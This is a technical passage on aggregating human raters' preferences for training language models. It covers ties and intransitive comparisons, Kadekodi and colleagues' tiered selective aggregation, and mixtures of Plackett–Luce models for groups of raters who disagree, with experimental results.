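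The same can happen with responses that differ slightly in quality. Suppose a rater notices a difference only if it exceeds 1 point, and A, B and C are worth 1.2, 0.6 and 0 points to that rater. The rater reports a tie between A and B, a tie between B and C, and a preference for A over C. Separate comparisons can record all three answers. If each tie counts as half a vote for each response, A gets 1.5 votes, B gets 1 and C gets 0.5, which is the right order even though the rater noticed only one difference.

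A rater may prefer response A to response C but see no difference between B and either of them. A ranking with ties cannot record this, because the rater must either tie all three or claim to see a difference between B and one of the others. Such rankings therefore lose some information about small differences, which become more common as models improve.

However, the list format makes it safe to pass ties to another rater. If the builder instead collected separate comparisons from the rater above, a second rater who ranks C, B, A could be drawn to break the ties. The first rater would then settle A over C, and the second would settle C over B and B over A. These answers form a cycle, although neither rater was inconsistent or careless.

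### Leaving some responses unranked

The methods so far try to order every pair of responses. Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, argue that a builder should sometimes leave pairs unordered. Their method sorts items into tiers and ranks two items only if they are in different tiers. Items in the same tier are not necessarily equal.

The builder chooses a dissent threshold τ, from 0 up to but not including one half. An item can go above another only if at most a share τ of raters fail to prefer it. A threshold of 0 therefore requires unanimity. With p raters, the algorithm works as follows:

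1. For every ordered pair of items i and j, count the raters who prefer i to j or are indifferent.
2. If the count exceeds τ × p, draw an arrow from i to j, which means that j cannot go above i.
3. Put items in the same tier if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other items.
4. Order the tiers in the direction of the remaining arrows.

Kadekodi and colleagues prove that this gives the unique set of tiers with the most comparisons at the chosen threshold. The builder can also compute the tiers for every threshold and then choose a threshold. For instance, a committee with money for three grants could look for the lowest threshold at which exactly three proposals share the top tier.

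Of the 50 raters in the earlier example who had preferences, 30 ranked the responses A, B, C and 20 ranked them B, C, A. At a threshold of 0, arrows run both ways between A and B and between A and C, so all three responses share a tier, although all 50 raters prefer B to C. The tiers stay the same until the threshold reaches 0.4, when the arrows from B to A and from C to A disappear and the responses separate into three tiers in the order A, B, C.

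The result changes if the builder includes the 50 indifferent raters. The method counts indifference as dissent, so 50 raters now favor B over C and 50 count as dissenters, and all three responses share a tier at every permitted threshold. With two responses, the method matches the majority-of-all-raters rule described earlier, except that it is stricter when the threshold is low. *On weakly and strongly popular rankings* (2021) applies both that rule and the majority-of-choosers rule to votes between whole rankings.

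Missing judgements also count as dissent, against both possible orders, so no comparison the method makes can change when the missing answers arrive. Adding a new item can merge tiers but can never reverse the order of two items, which can happen under the Borda rule. However, sparse data produce no ranking, which Kadekodi and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. In HelpSteer3, where very few of the raters saw any given pair, counting the others' answers as missing would put every response in one tier.

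The researchers tested the method on five datasets. The table shows the results at the highest useful threshold. It also shows the largest share of pairs that the Borda rule reversed in 100 trials when the researchers flipped a random tenth of the preferences.

| Dataset | Raters | Items | Tiers | Pairs left unranked | Pairs reversed by Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball coaches | 100 | 7 | 4 | 28.6% | 19.0% |
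| Seasons of *Survivor* | 6 | 39 | 5 | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| US law schools | 5 | 20 | 15 | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Computer science departments | 5 | 175 | 3 | 95.5% | 3.1% |
| Types of sushi | 5,000 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 2.2% |

The selective method reversed no pairs in any of these trials, but in four of the five datasets, removing or flipping a tenth of the preferences eliminated every comparison at this threshold. For sushi, a complete ranking of ten types became a single tier. A lower threshold tolerates more missing answers but ranks fewer pairs to begin with.

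In another experiment, Kadekodi and colleagues trained a small language model to detect toxic conversations using the combined labels of five raters, then tested it against the labels of 118 other raters. The average of the false-positive and false-negative rates was 39.9% with selective labels and 44.5% with Borda labels. The model's error rate was 40% or less for about 60% of the test raters with selective labels, but for roughly 20% of them with Borda or majority labels.

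This is encouraging, but it does not test how the method treats indifference. Raters had labelled each conversation separately as toxic, benign or unsure, so two conversations with the same label looked like a tie even if the rater thought one was much worse. The researchers therefore dropped the "unsure" answers and counted only raters who put one conversation above the other, so the threshold no longer limits the share of all raters whom the ranking overrules.

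The main objection to leaving out pairs from the same tier is that a language model still has to answer. Kadekodi and colleagues accept that abstention is impossible in an election, which must produce a winner, and a chatbot is in a similar position. Without those pairs, the choice between the responses depends on the starting model and on what the reward model learned from other pairs. If the starting model gives response B nine times in ten, the trained policy may well continue to do so, even though the raters never endorsed B. Labelling the pairs 0.5 would be worse, because it would record the raters' disagreement as a judgement that the responses are equally good.

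Before training, a builder can still use tiers to decide where to collect more judgements and to find prompts that may need an answer presenting several views. Tiers are much less useful as the only source of labels.

### Separate rankings for separate groups

Another way to avoid forcing a single ranking on people who disagree is to fit several. A mixture of Plackett–Luce models assumes that raters belong to k groups, each with its own scores. The probability of a ballot is then

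P(ballot) = α₁P₁(ballot) + … + αₖPₖ(ballot),

where α₁ to αₖ are the sizes of the groups as shares of the population. The builder does not need to know who belongs to which group. Training alternates between estimating how likely each ballot is to come from each group and refitting the groups' scores with those probabilities as weights.

Short ballots may not contain enough information to identify groups of raters with different preferences. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equal groups, one that ranks four responses A, B, C, D and another that ranks them B, A, D, C. If each rater sees at most three responses, the ballots look the same as those from two equal groups that rank A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. To tell these cases apart, the builder must know whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and only a ballot with all four responses shows that.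 In general, the builder cannot identify k groups from ballots of m responses if m is at most 2k − 1, so pairs are not enough even for two groups.

Raters do not always have to rank every response. Zhao and Xia prove that top-three ballots are enough to identify two groups, and so are top-two ballots combined with separate pairs.

Li and colleagues lengthen short ballots by generating extra responses with the starting model and placing them, unordered, below the ones that raters ranked. This assumes the generated responses are worse, and when they checked with trained ranking models, over 81% of them scored below the existing ones. They then fitted mixtures with a small language model, Qwen-3-0.6B, on two datasets, UltraFeedback and Persona. UltraFeedback ranks four responses by each of four criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, and they treated each criterion as a group. Persona has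 pairwise choices from 12 demographic profiles.

| Measure | UltraFeedback | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots assigned to the right group, new method | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Ballots assigned to the right group, best mixture of Bradley–Terry models | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, new method | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, best other method | 63.3% | 57.7% |

On UltraFeedback, using one Plackett–Luce model instead of a mixture reduced ranking accuracy from 75.0% to 65.5%. Splitting the rankings into pairs reduced it only to 71.6%, a difference not much larger than the variation between training runs. Modeling several groups therefore seems to matter more here than keeping the rankings whole.

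The generated responses warrant more caution because no rater judged them. They cannot supply new evidence about what raters want, so any benefit must come from the assumption that they belong at the bottom or from its effect on training. The researchers also chose UltraFeedback examples on which the criteria produced different rankings, while the rankings of real groups of raters probably overlap much more.

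Unlike tiers, a mixture gives the developer a usable ranking for each group. But the developer still has to decide which group's ranking to use for each user, perhaps by asking new users to rank a few responses. Li and colleagues' method also assigns no probability to ties among ranked responses. The developer could add Firth and colleagues' tie parameters to each group's model, so that raters who see no difference between two responses would not have to invent an order to join a group.
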